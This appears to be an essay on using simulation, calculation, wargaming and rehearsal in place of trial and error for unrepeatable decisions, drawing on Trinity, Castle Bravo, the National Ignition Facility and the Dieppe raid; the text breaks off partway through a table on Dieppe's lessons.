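# Simulation, wargaming and rehearsal as substitutes for trial and error in unrepeatable decisions

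## What replaces trial and error when a decision cannot be repeated

A decision is unrepeatable when nobody can undo its failure, or correct it with a second attempt, without unacceptable losses. Examples include the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944, the first nuclear weapon test, Trinity, in 1945, and a crewed landing on the Moon. A large deliberate intervention in the climate would be another. People who face such a decision cannot learn by failing a few times. Instead, they calculate, test components, rehearse, train crews in simulators and play the plan against an opponent. Somebody then has to judge whether this preparation is good enough to act on.

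Simulation, wargaming and rehearsal have a mixed record as substitutes for trial and error. In *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, Caffrey (2000) writes that centuries of military gaming have produced both "life-saving insights and dangerous mirages". How well such substitutes can work has recently become a question for AI too, because engineers train robots and other AI systems in simulators, and a good enough simulation might let such a system succeed at an action it can attempt only once.

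### What trial and error supplies

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, breaks trial and error into five steps: establish a policy, observe its effects, try to correct the undesired ones, observe the new outcome, and correct again. The main attraction of this procedure is that it requires very little foresight. It also gives planners at least four things they would otherwise have to get elsewhere.

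Trial and error is probably most valuable for revealing faults nobody thought to look for. American industry released enormous quantities of synthetic chemicals while knowing almost nothing about their effects on health or wildlife, and people discovered the harm from the insecticide DDT through its use.

Trials also produce measurements. When Major W. R. Livermore of the US Army adapted German wargame rules for American officers in 1883, he compared the German casualty tables with statistics from the American Civil War and Prussia's recent wars. Caffrey recounts that the tables usually predicted too few casualties, so Livermore adjusted them, a correction he could make only with data from real wars.

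Another substitute is practised skill. *Why (we think) facilitation works*, a paper on learning in health care, cites a large literature in which performance improves across industries as workers repeat a routine. Hospitals learned this way when they adopted minimally invasive heart surgery.

A record of success rates comes last and accumulates slowly. A procedure that fails one time in ten will get through ten trials without a failure about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), so a short clean record is weak evidence of safety. But a long record shows directly how often the procedure works, which is what a commander or regulator most wants to know.

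### What makes a decision unrepeatable

Morone and Woodhouse argue that trial and error works well when the effects of errors are bearably mild and intelligible feedback arrives fairly promptly. Decisions can fail to meet these conditions in several ways. The damage may be irreversible, as when a species dies out or when pollution reaches an aquifer that takes centuries to regenerate. It may be reversible in principle but take so much money or so many lives that no one could bear it twice. Or evidence of the error may come too late. Persuasive evidence against DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and people kept adding to the damage throughout that time.

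An opponent creates a further difficulty. A failed surprise attack warns the enemy, so a second attempt faces a different problem from the first. When American planners prepared the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, they quickly ruled out a joint operation with the Pakistanis because, according to SOFREP, an outlet that covers special forces, they expected leaks to compromise the mission. A failed first raid would have revealed even more than those leaks.

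Morone and Woodhouse treat their two conditions as matters of degree, and David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had earlier worked out what the degree depends on. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that, in his view, it depends on how long it takes to discover and remedy a mistake, how much the mistake costs in the meantime, and how much the remedy costs. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure all make correction harder. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power and the space shuttle, but also in high-rise housing and large irrigation schemes. A project can therefore be close to unrepeatable without being especially dangerous, because so much money has already gone into building it.

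If unrepeatability is a matter of degree, planners can sometimes reduce it before they simulate anything. In the mid-1970s, when biologists had begun to splice genes between organisms, the US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, so that any organism that escaped the laboratory would be very unlikely to establish itself. These rules made errors bearable, so regulators could return to trial and error, and they eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that keeping a decision easy to correct is itself expensive, because somebody must pay for the monitoring and for any errors. Some actions, such as raiding a house, also cannot be carried out in small steps.

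Engineers may learn less than they hope from even a deliberate full-scale failure. They could in principle melt down a large nuclear reactor in a remote place, but each test would show only one of the many courses a meltdown can take, so Morone and Woodhouse doubt that even several tests would settle much. Reactor engineers studied pieces of the problem instead. In the early 1950s they feared that boiling water would make a reactor unstable. The fear proved wrong when they let the water boil in small experimental reactors, and designs with boiling water followed.

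### Models, simulations, wargames and rehearsals

A model is a simplified representation of a system, whether physical, mathematical or on paper. Caffrey also requires the representation to be proportional to the original, so a blueprint of an aircraft is a model but a painting of it is not. A simulation is a model run forward in time. In his example, a small wing with the proportions of a full-sized one is a model, and it becomes a simulation when someone puts it in a wind tunnel and measures the effect of different wind speeds.

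A computer simulation works in much the same way. The user sets initial conditions, runs the program and observes one possible behaviour of the system. The National Academies' *Creating and Improving Intellectual and Technological Infrastructure for M&S*, advice to the American military on modelling and simulation, notes that this suits "what if" questions, because the user can change the starting conditions and run the program again. It is poorly suited to the reverse question of under what conditions the plan would work.

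A wargame adds people who want different outcomes. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, adopts the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a war game as "a warfare model or simulation" that involves no operations by actual military forces, and in which events both affect and depend on the decisions of players "representing the opposing sides". A battle that a computer plays out alone is thus a simulation but not a wargame. Caffrey counts Red Flag, an exercise with an aggressor force, as a wargame because it has a thinking opponent, but he excludes a mobility exercise, which has none. Perla's definition would exclude both, since real forces take part. The opponent seems the more useful test for preparing a decision, so a wargame here means a simulated conflict whose course depends on the decisions of opposing players.

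In a rehearsal, the people who will carry out a plan practice all or part of it with the real equipment but without the real stakes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that before the Abbottabad raid, the assault team practiced fighting its way in and out of a one-acre mock-up of the compound, timing and coordinating every move.

The methods combine well. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of staff of the Prussian army from the mid-nineteenth century, took students of its War College to an actual invasion corridor and had them agree on a battle plan. They then split into two equal teams and played the plan out on a map, with the most senior officer after Moltke commanding the invaders. The next day, to check the marching times, Moltke had the local garrison march a few hundred soldiers along routes that the plan assigned to thousands. This test could underestimate the times, because a few hundred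 men clog a road less than several thousand do.

That last weakness concerns fidelity, or how closely a model or rehearsal matches reality in the respects that decide the outcome. It is easy to mistake detail for fidelity. Highly detailed combat models often predicted losses and rates of movement far above anything observed in real operations. The National Academies suggest this was probably because the models still left out many real delays and frictions. Rubel places games on a scale from chess, which keeps only the essence of conflict, to elaborate simulations, and argues that designers should add only as much realism as the purpose requires, since irrelevant detail can hide what the players came to learn.

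Set against the four benefits of trial and error, the methods compare roughly like this:

| Method | Unknown faults | Measured quantities | Practised skill | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation from a model | Shortfalls that follow from its own assumptions | Predictions, as good as the measured inputs | Little | None |
| Simulation | Unexpected interactions among the parts it contains | Real measurements if the apparatus is physical, otherwise predictions | Considerable, if people operate it | A rate for the simulated system |
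| Wargame | Flaws in the plan that an opponent can exploit | Few, except on how staffs communicate and decide | Practice in deciding against an opponent | None from a single game |
| Rehearsal | Faults of timing, equipment and coordination | Real times and loads, under the rehearsal's conditions | The most | A rate under the rehearsal's conditions |

Each method yields real observations of the parts that are not simulated. A wind tunnel, for example, uses real air. Rubel makes the same point about games that study command. The players sit in separate cells and pass real orders over real networks, so an analyst can treat what happens there much like experimental data, but a table or a roll of dice determines whether a ship sinks. He warns that analysts should also discount the players' boldness, because people take risks in a game that they would not take with lives at stake.

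Success rates are the hardest part of trial and error to replace. Most wargames take place once, so they can't produce success rates, but in Rubel's view they can reliably show the nature of the problem, including potential flaws in a plan and gaps in command or supply. A computer can simulate the same battle ten thousand times and produce a success rate, but that rate applies to the model. Finding out whether it also applies to the real world requires validation, which means comparing the simulation's predictions with observations of the real system.

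### Illustration: thirty hidden faults

Some invented numbers separate two things that preparation can improve, repetition and fidelity. Suppose a plan contains 30 hidden faults. The rehearsal can reproduce 24 of them. The other 6 depend on something that the rehearsal lacks, perhaps a piece of terrain or an enemy's reaction. Each run exposes, on average, half of the reproducible faults that remain, and the planners fix every fault they see without creating new ones. After *n* runs the expected number of faults left in the plan is

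24 × (1/2)ⁿ + 6

| Runs completed | Faults exposed in the latest run | Reproducible faults left | Faults out of reach | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6 | 6.02 |

Four runs are worth doing because they remove three quarters of the faults. But the 6 in the formula does not depend on *n*, so no number of runs brings the total below 6. The planners see only the column of newly exposed faults, which falls towards zero. Anyone who extrapolates from it after the fourth run will expect 1.5 more faults, when the plan still contains 7.5.

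If the planners improve the rehearsal so that it reproduces 27 of the 30 faults, four runs leave about 4.7 (27/16 + 3), fewer than the original rehearsal could reach in a thousand runs. Real faults differ in how easily they show and how much they matter, so it is a simplification to assume that each run halves the remaining reproducible faults. But the floor, which is the number of faults the rehearsal cannot reproduce, does not depend on that assumption.

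The Abbottabad raid seems to have run into a fault that its rehearsals could not reveal. The team used two practice sites, and according to Nellis Air Force Base's account of the operation, the one in Nevada matched the elevation and ground conditions the team would face in Pakistan. Both sites had chain-link fences where the real compound had thick walls. During the raid, the first helicopter suddenly lost altitude as its pilot tried to land in the courtyard, and its tail struck a wall. Time's *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden* attributes this to the extra weight of stealth equipment and warmer air than expected, and adds that the solid walls likely made the rotor's downwash worse. If so, more practice in the fenced yards would not have revealed the problem. The planners evidently knew that altitude mattered and reproduced it, but nobody seems to have considered how replacing the walls with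 fences would change the airflow.

The mission still succeeded. The pilot, relying on his training, buried the aircraft's nose in the dirt and avoided a worse crash, and the admiral in command told Washington that his men were prepared for this contingency. Skill and spare options limit the harm a hidden fault causes, though they do not reduce the number of such faults.

A second method that misses different faults can also lower the floor. A hover test between solid walls, or a calculation of the airflow inside them, might have caught what the full rehearsal could not, and neither requires a complete plan. If the second method can detect four of the six remaining faults, the floor drops to two.

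## Calculating and testing the parts: the first nuclear explosions

Before the summer of 1945 nobody had seen a nuclear explosion, and the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, hoped to produce one on its first attempt. Bainbridge (1976), in *Trinity*, his official account of the test he directed, explains why the physicists wanted a test. The step from theory and laboratory experiments to a working bomb was enormous, and if the first attempt failed over enemy territory, the United States would lose the advantage of surprise and might hand the enemy a large amount of recoverable plutonium. The Trinity test of 16 July was therefore a trial run for an attack that would be hard to repeat. But plutonium was so scarce that the trial was also hard to repeat, so the laboratory divided the explosion into parts that it could calculate or test separately.

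Los Alamos also built a simpler uranium bomb, for which it relied only on calculating and testing the parts. According to Lewis's history of the laboratory's computing, *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), there would probably be enough uranium for only one bomb by that summer. The first full-scale trial of the uranium design was the attack on Hiroshima.

### Simulating an implosion on punched cards

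The laboratory had first hoped to use plutonium in the simpler gun design too, by firing two pieces of it together. In the summer of 1944, measurements by Emilio Segrè's group showed that this would not work, because the plutonium would begin to react before the pieces had come together. The alternative was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. Nobody could solve the equations for such a collapse exactly, and there was little plutonium to experiment with, so the theorists calculated the collapse numerically, in small time steps.

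At first people did this kind of arithmetic by hand, with desktop calculators. The laboratory's computing group began in spring 1943 with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists on the staff, and eventually grew to 25. A supervisor broke each problem into pieces so that several people could work on it at once, and the group ran important calculations twice to catch mistakes. In late 1943 the group was struggling to keep up with calculations for the gun-like design, so the laboratory ordered IBM punched-card machines, which most customers used for accounting. Before they arrived, the laboratory began shifting its attention to implosion. Realistic implosion problems were impractical to work out by hand, so it used the machines for those.

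Operators punched the starting conditions onto cards and fed the deck through the machines in sequence. One pass took about a dozen machine operations and advanced the simulated implosion by one time step. When the shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the calculation became too complicated for the machines, so the human computers did that part before the machines resumed.

In March 1944, before the machines had arrived, the theorists rehearsed the calculation by hand. The physicist Richard Feynman and two colleagues had each member of the hand-computing group perform a single operation, such as adding or multiplying, as a machine would, and pass the result on by index card. The group worked at the speed the physicists expected from the machines. When Feynman later raced the group against the machines, the people kept up for two days, then fell behind as they tired.

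Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a simulation solves its equations correctly. Part of this work at Los Alamos was dealing with errors caused by dust, which made the machines' relays stick. Operators had no time to repeat whole problems. Because the theorists had chosen a numerical procedure that tolerated small errors, the operators corrected mistakes only in the more significant digits.

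The first implosion problem took three months. Most of the operators were soldiers with technical training who did not know what they were calculating, and Feynman thought this slowed them down. Once he got permission to explain the project to them, they began devising their own improvements. They colour-coded the cards so that two or three problems could circulate at once, at slightly different stages, and the time per problem fell to about three weeks. According to Lewis, the group completed eight problems by the end of 1944 and seventeen in 1945.

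That is a tiny number of simulations by later standards, but it was enough to change the design. Until late 1944 the laboratory had concentrated on a hollow core, but the simulations suggested that an uneven implosion might prevent it from coming together properly. A solid core, which the physicist Robert Christy had proposed in September, looked more promising. The laboratory's leaders ordered detailed simulations of Christy's version and then chose to build it. They needed to know only which design was more likely to work, which did not require an accurate prediction of the explosion's size. An error that affected both designs about equally would not have changed the comparison.

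Calculations could also go wrong on much more familiar materials. The laboratory first planned to explode the bomb inside Jumbo, a huge steel vessel, so that the plutonium could be recovered if the nuclear reaction failed. Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division, and two colleagues calculated how large an explosion such vessels could contain, but in experiments the best steel vessels held only about half the predicted charge. The engineer Roy Carlson made a more complete analysis, which scale models supported, and a manufacturer delivered the 214-ton vessel.

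The test group then decided not to use Jumbo. Plutonium production was improving and confidence in the bomb had grown, but a major reason was that Jumbo would have spoiled the measurements, especially those of the blast. Bainbridge adds that a failed shot inside Jumbo could have left debris capable of starting a chain reaction unless someone added boron.

### The 100-ton rehearsal

On 7 May 1945 the test group blew up about 100 tons of conventional explosive (later histories give 108) in the New Mexico desert, as a dress rehearsal for the people and to calibrate the instruments for measuring air blast and earth shock.

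The planners scaled the distances so that the smaller explosion would resemble the larger one. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of its energy. They expected the bomb to release the energy of 4,000 to 5,000 tons of TNT at a height of 100 feet, and they placed the centre of the rehearsal stack 28 feet above the ground. The bomb's height was about 3.6 times the stack's, and the cube of 3.6 is about 46, so 100 tons at 28 feet corresponds to roughly 4,600 tons at 100 feet. The group used the same scaling to move many of the instruments closer.

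Before this shot, the blast tables came from charges of 66 pounds. By the modern estimate of Trinity's yield, extrapolating from those charges to the real bomb would have meant multiplying the energy by roughly 750,000. Starting from 100 tons reduced the factor to about 250. The larger charge was just as useful for predicting earth shock, because formulas that fitted short distances disagreed enormously at long ones.

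One of these extrapolations was wrong. The group had threaded tubes of radioactive solution through the explosives to imitate, at a low level, the products of a nuclear explosion. Scaling up from smaller shots had predicted that 10 percent of the radioactivity would remain in the soil within 300 feet, but the survey found 2 percent, according to *Report on First Trinity Test*, Tolman's (1945) memorandum to General Leslie Groves, the head of the atomic bomb project. Tolman attributed the difference to the stronger updraft from a larger charge, which the simple scaling law did not allow for. This is a structural error, one caused by something the model leaves out or represents wrongly. Repeating the small shots would not have revealed it, and would only have made people more confident in the 10 percent prediction.

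The rehearsal also exposed a long list of human and organisational faults:

- Two operators failed to push the buttons that started their cameras. The remedy was to put the cameras on automatic controls.
- Only 2 of 47 flash bombs, which the passing blast wave should have set off, actually fired. Tolman blamed an operator who had left a switch open, though the version of his memorandum that Bainbridge printed blames a shortage of batteries.
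- A jeep broke down in the middle of the night, and its two occupants spent so long trying to repair it that they never put water into one of the gauges. Before July the group obtained more vehicles and laid about 20 miles of blacktop road.
- Some people went into the test area without authorisation to put out mice for a biological experiment and damaged electrical connections on the way.

Electrical interference between circuits was probably the most important technical fault. Receivers meant to time the blast wave had worked well on a small calibration shot, but on the main shot they picked up many stray signals from other equipment. A test of one instrument alone could easily miss this. The group therefore set a date after which nobody could bring more equipment into the area, which left time for practice runs with everything in place. According to Atomic Archive's *Countdown*, a history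 of the weeks before Trinity, Bainbridge later recalled that a new experiment had to be "awfully good" to get in after the deadline.

One of the remedies loosened the rules. In the last hours before the May shot, guards admitted only people on a prepared list to each station, so an electronics specialist who urgently needed to reach another shelter could be delayed while somebody telephoned for permission. For the July test, Bainbridge gave anyone with legitimate business free access to the whole area. The final check that everybody was accounted for took about 30 minutes in May and 15 in July.

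More rehearsals followed from 11 to 14 July. The group had planned to hold them in the afternoon, but thunderstorms during the first one disrupted the observation aircraft and caused electrical interference on the lines, so the later ones took place at other times of day.

Bainbridge gives the May rehearsal much of the credit for the high proportion of measurements that succeeded in July. This seems plausible, although nobody can say how many would have failed without it. But the rehearsal involved neither an implosion nor a nuclear reaction, so it could not show whether the bomb would work.

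### The last component tests

The full assembly had its own practice firing, without nuclear material, on 14 July. Edward Creutz, the physicist in charge, reported a failure. The unit for triggering the bomb also failed its final trial, after months of successful ones. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Trinity Test* (2014), Bethe showed the next day that both Creutz's practice equipment and the trigger unit had worn out from overuse. The equipment for the real test was comparatively new.

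George Kistiakowsky, who led the work on explosives, later remembered Bethe's finding differently. He said Bethe had shown that even a perfect implosion would have produced the same alarming instrument readings. By his account, the fault lay in the physicists' idea of what a good result should look like, rather than in the hardware. Under either account, the physicists had learned nothing about whether the real bomb would work.

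A smaller surprise came during the final assembly, when two main parts of the bomb that machinists had made to fit precisely would not go together. The plutonium had warmed itself and expanded on the journey from Los Alamos, while the other part had stayed cold. The crew left the two in contact for a minute or two until their temperatures evened out, and the parts then slid together. Inspecting each part separately, at the same temperature, would not have revealed the problem.

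### Predicting the size of the explosion

The planners prepared for a yield, or energy release, of 100 to 10,000 tons of TNT. As late as 10 July they considered 4,000 tons most probable. Scientists who were not directly involved in the test ran a betting pool, and most of them guessed low. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reputedly chose 200 tons and made a separate bet that the bomb would not work. The physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18,000 tons, which he picked because others had already taken all the low numbers.

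| Estimate before the test | Tons of TNT | Modern estimate divided by this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer's guess | 200 | 124 |
| Planners' most probable yield | 4,000 | 6.2 |
| Top of the planning range | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Rabi's guess | 18,000 | 1.4 |
| Edward Teller's guess | about 45,000 | 0.55 |

The modern estimate in the last column, 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000, comes from *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021). The laboratory's first figure was about 18,000 tons, and the official one later rose to 21,000. All these figures depend on comparing how much plutonium underwent fission with how much remained in the debris. In 1945 the result varied by about 20 percent from one sample to another, and the most useful fission products decayed within days or months, so nobody could measure them again later. Selby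 and colleagues instead measured the stable atoms into which those products had decayed, and found tiny excesses of them in thirteen samples of trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand.

A prediction can be checked only as precisely as someone can measure the outcome. A physicist who compared the wartime calculations with the first measured yield would have used a figure about 27 percent lower than the modern one.

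Lewis writes that Trinity verified the calculations for the chosen design. That is fair for the choice of design, since the bomb worked and gave a good yield, but harder to accept for the yield forecast, because the explosion was six times larger than the planners thought most probable. Atomic Archive describes the estimates as conservative. A low yield estimate is cautious when a general is deciding whether the bomb is worth dropping, but risky when someone is deciding how far away people should stand.

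The planners dealt with this by setting a separate, higher limit for safety. Bainbridge says they protected people and structures against yields up to 200,000 tons, but Atomic Archive puts the limit at 20,000 tons. If the lower number is correct, the explosion exceeded the safety limit by about a quarter.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that fusion released enough heat to start more fusion nearby, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere, so nobody could study the risk by trial and error.

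Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how the project handled the question during the war. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, and Compton later recalled that they agreed on the need for further experiments. Bethe estimated that the bomb would not produce a high enough temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured the central quantity, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists had to go ahead with theoretical estimates.

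Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the best-known calculation in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946, more than a year after Trinity. It therefore cannot have been the basis for approving the test, although the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

The calculation compares two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air. Meanwhile the electrons in the air lose energy by emitting X-rays, and because air is transparent to these, the energy escapes instead of keeping the region hot. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists expressed the margin as a safety factor:

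safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. If it falls below 1, the reaction can sustain itself.

Because they did not know the true fusion rate, they chose assumptions that made ignition seem more likely. They assumed that nearly every collision that brought two nuclei into contact made them react, so they calculated the chance of a reaction from the full geometric size of the nuclei. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, close to the most that the plausible reactions could supply, and that the fragments deposited all their energy on the spot, where it would do most to keep the reaction going.

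Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at slightly more than 10 million electronvolts, or over 100 billion degrees. At that point the air would still lose energy 60 percent faster than it gained it. The margin for an actual bomb was wider, because the minimum applies at a temperature vastly higher than the few million degrees to which a bomb heats the surrounding air, and it already includes the exaggerated reaction rate. The physicists identified a further cooling process, in which X-rays carry off additional energy from the electrons, and treated it as an extra margin.

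The planners wanted a yield forecast close to the truth, but the ignition calculation could be inaccurate as long as its errors favoured burning. If the air cools under assumptions that all favour burning, it will also cool under realistic ones. A calculation can therefore support an unrepeatable decision without being accurate, provided the people doing it know which way each assumption errs.

The calculation was vulnerable to anything Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had not thought to include. They conceded that the atmosphere might conceivably burn in a less simple way than the one they had analysed. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and experimental data were lacking. Their safety factor did not cover the chance that the argument contained a mistake.

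Some of the further work was done in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and other medium-weight nuclei fuse. For reasons of secrecy, nobody told the experimenters directly why the results were wanted. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that the 1946 report had overestimated the likelihood of fusion, as intended. Worry about igniting the air nevertheless continued through the years of testing, because bombs grew far more powerful than Trinity and one safe explosion was little evidence that an explosion a thousand times larger would be safe. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test in 1961 showed directly that even a bomb of that size did not ignite the air.

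### Castle Bravo: two failed predictions

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. By then Los Alamos had electronic computers and almost nine years of results from earlier explosions. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the maximum predicted yield as 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb released 15 megatons.

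The main cause was a wrong assumption about the fuel, which contained two isotopes, or forms, of lithium. The designers assumed that only one would react, but both did (Wellerstein, 2014, *Castle Bravo at 60*). This too was a structural error, so repeating the calculation would not have exposed it.

Wellerstein doubts that the designers forgot about the other isotope. They were already planning to test it as a fuel, so they must have considered how it would burn, though they did not expect good results. If he is right, they judged that they could safely neglect it. In the 1946 atmospheric calculation, Teller and his colleagues gave a reaction they had not measured about the highest rate they could justify, whereas the designers of Bravo seem to have given a reaction they were unsure about a rate of roughly zero. That may have been a reasonable best guess, but it could not produce a true maximum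 yield.

The Bravo forecast was proportionally more accurate than Trinity's. Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the predicted maximum, while Trinity's was 6.2 times the yield forecast as most probable. However, Bravo's error was equivalent to 9 million tons of TNT, and there were inhabited islands downwind.

Both the yield and the wind contributed to what happened to the people on those islands. The planners had expected the wind to carry the fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, over open ocean, but it blew the fallout over inhabited atolls. The authorities had to evacuate the islanders, many of whom suffered serious long-term illness. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of its crew later died, although historians still disagree about whether the radiation or the medical treatment killed him.

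Several features of the test made the fallout especially bad. About 10 of the 15 megatons came from fission, which creates most of the radioactive products. The bomb also exploded at ground level on a coral reef, and the coral broke into particles heavy enough to fall back before losing much of their radioactivity. The planners could have known all this in advance. Even an explosion of the predicted 6 megatons, in the same place and wind, would probably have contaminated inhabited islands.

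Many planners had misread an earlier test. In 1952 the United States had exploded Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton hydrogen device, at another Pacific atoll. The wind blew most of its fallout north over the open sea, but the monitoring teams measured only what fell to the south, where there were islands, so these planners believed that Mike had produced very little fallout. Wellerstein notes that the government had mapped fallout downwind of Trinity and of many tests in Nevada, so the physicists understood that it could travel far. At the Pacific tests, they generally did not take measurements where most of it went.

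This was a failure of validation. The forecasters had observed a full-scale explosion, which is usually the best evidence available, but they had no measurements from downwind and treated that lack of data as evidence of safety. Wellerstein concludes that the radiological disaster was avoidable despite the uncertainty about yield and weather, and the history of the Mike test makes this hard to dispute.

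Trinity had given some warning about fallout. Groves recalled that a physicist raised it as a serious problem only about six months before the test. The Army then stationed 160 men nearby with vehicles to evacuate ranches and towns if necessary. People from the surrounding counties have since attributed cancers and other illnesses to the fallout. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers the full effect difficult or impossible to measure, partly because the authorities did little at the time to assess people's health.

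### Simulation after the end of testing

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories have assessed their bombs through a programme called stockpile stewardship, which combines computer simulation with inspections of ageing parts and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The simulations draw on data from more than a thousand past tests. Physicists can simulate an old explosion, compare the result with what instruments recorded at the time, and correct the code where the two differ.

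The simulations are most trustworthy for weapons that closely resemble tested ones, and less so for new designs or for materials older than any in a past test. Agreement with old test data is also weaker evidence of accuracy if physicists adjusted the program to fit those data.

The National Ignition Facility in California shows how inaccurate such programs can be under new conditions. It opened in 2009 and uses 192 lasers to compress tiny capsules of fusion fuel, partly to supply data for stockpile stewardship. Simulations had suggested that it could achieve ignition, commonly defined there as producing more fusion energy than the lasers deliver to the target. Its managers aimed to achieve this by the end of September 2012, but the facility missed the deadline, with energy yields far below the forecasts. The real capsules imploded less evenly than the simulated ones, and unwanted material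 mixed into the fuel and cooled it.

After a failed shot, though, the physicists could change the capsule or the laser pulse and fire again, and they did so for another decade. On 5 December 2022 a shot released about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Before that shot, a team at the facility had combined simulations with data from previous attempts and estimated the chance of ignition at above 70 percent. The forecast was useful, but it came only after years of the trial and error that simulation is supposed to replace.

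It is now less certain that the United States will keep relying on simulation for its weapons. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. American policy was still unsettled at the start of 2026.

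## Rehearsing the whole operation: from Dieppe to Normandy

Engineers can test a landing craft or a naval gun by itself, but a landing on a defended coast depends mostly on thousands of people reaching the right beach in the right order under fire. Before the invasion of Normandy on 6 June 1944, the Allies tried out the whole sequence, first in a raid on the French port of Dieppe, where they suffered heavy casualties, and then in a long series of exercises on English beaches. They had good reason to, because they would have lost much of their landing fleet if the invasion had failed.

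### The raid on Dieppe

Combined Operations Headquarters, the British organisation for raids and amphibious warfare, began planning the Dieppe raid in April 1942 under Vice-Admiral Lord Louis Mountbatten. The plan listed sixteen targets, including an airfield, a radar station and a pharmaceutical factory. *Raid on Dieppe (Naval Operations)* (1959), the Admiralty's staff history, describes these as minor. The main purpose was to learn whether an invading army could attack a defended port directly or would have to land on open beaches away from it. The planners also wanted to try their landing craft under fire and to land tanks against opposition. Nobody had made a major assault landing since Gallipoli in 1915, so the planners had little recent experience to draw on.

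The raiders, mostly Canadian, rehearsed near Bridport in Dorset, on a stretch of coast that resembled Dieppe. The first exercise, Yukon I, took place on 11–12 June. According to *At the War's Turning-Point, 1942*, a chapter of the Canadian Army's official summary of the war, boat crews landed units miles from the correct beaches, and the tank landing craft arrived more than an hour late. Mountbatten postponed the raid and ordered a second rehearsal, Yukon II, which took place on 22–24 June and went much better. The papers of the naval commander, Baillie-Grohman, for this exercise survive as *Plan, orders and briefing programme for 'Yukon II'* (1942).

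The two exercises tested navigation and timing, but they couldn't test whether the bombardment was heavy enough, because nobody was defending Bridport. On 5 June, six days before Yukon I, the commanders had weakened the bombardment by giving up a heavy air raid on Dieppe. The air commander could not promise to hit the houses along the seafront and thought that bombing might only alert the Germans, while the army commander feared that rubble would block his tanks. Rear-Admiral Harold Baillie-Grohman, who commanded the naval force, wanted a battleship, but his superiors said that if one sank, they could not present the raid to the public as a success. That left fighters, some light bombers and destroyers with 4-inch guns.

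Bad weather delayed the raid in early July. On 7 July German aircraft hit two troopships, and the commanders called the operation off the same day because the weather was still poor. General Bernard Montgomery, who was responsible for the army's side of the plan, recommended cancelling it "for all time", because several thousand men who had been told the target were about to leave their ships.

About a week later Combined Operations Headquarters revived the raid, since it had a finished plan and a trained force. To keep the secret this time, units travelled straight from their stations to several ports and sailed the same evening, and most of the men learned of the raid only on 18 August. These measures kept the Germans from getting any warning, but they also ruled out another full rehearsal, although the plan had changed since June. Commandos arriving by sea had replaced parachute troops,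 and the whole operation now had to fit within a single tide.

About 6,100 soldiers took part on 19 August, including 4,963 Canadians. Before dawn the easternmost group of boats ran into a small German convoy, and the fight scattered most of a commando unit. At Puys, a narrow beach east of the port, the plan relied on landing in the dark. The first wave arrived 17 minutes late, when it was already getting light, and two German platoons stopped a Canadian battalion. Delays had been much worse in Yukon I, and Yukon II had apparently reassured everyone, but even a small delay could still make the plan fail.

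Guns on the headlands fired along the main beach from both sides. Twenty-eight tanks got ashore and none returned. Only No. 4 Commando, which destroyed a coastal battery west of the town, took all its objectives.

The planners had been roughly right about the number of soldiers in the town, which was one battalion with attached troops, but *At the War's Turning-Point, 1942* concludes that they underestimated the ground and the fortifications. The Admiralty history counts 3,367 Canadians killed, wounded or captured, 68 percent of those who sailed, and 907 of them died. The Germans had about 590 casualties. Henry (1996), in *The Planning, Intelligence, Execution and Aftermath of the Dieppe Raid*, writes that no other Western Allied operation of the war had so many casualties in proportion to the forces involved.

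### Did Dieppe teach the lessons of Normandy?

In October 1942, Combined Operations Headquarters issued a long report on the Dieppe raid. Its main lessons resemble what the Allies did in 1944, but people seem to have understood most of them before the raid.

| Lesson in the report | What changed before Normandy | Signs that people knew it earlier |
|---|---|---|
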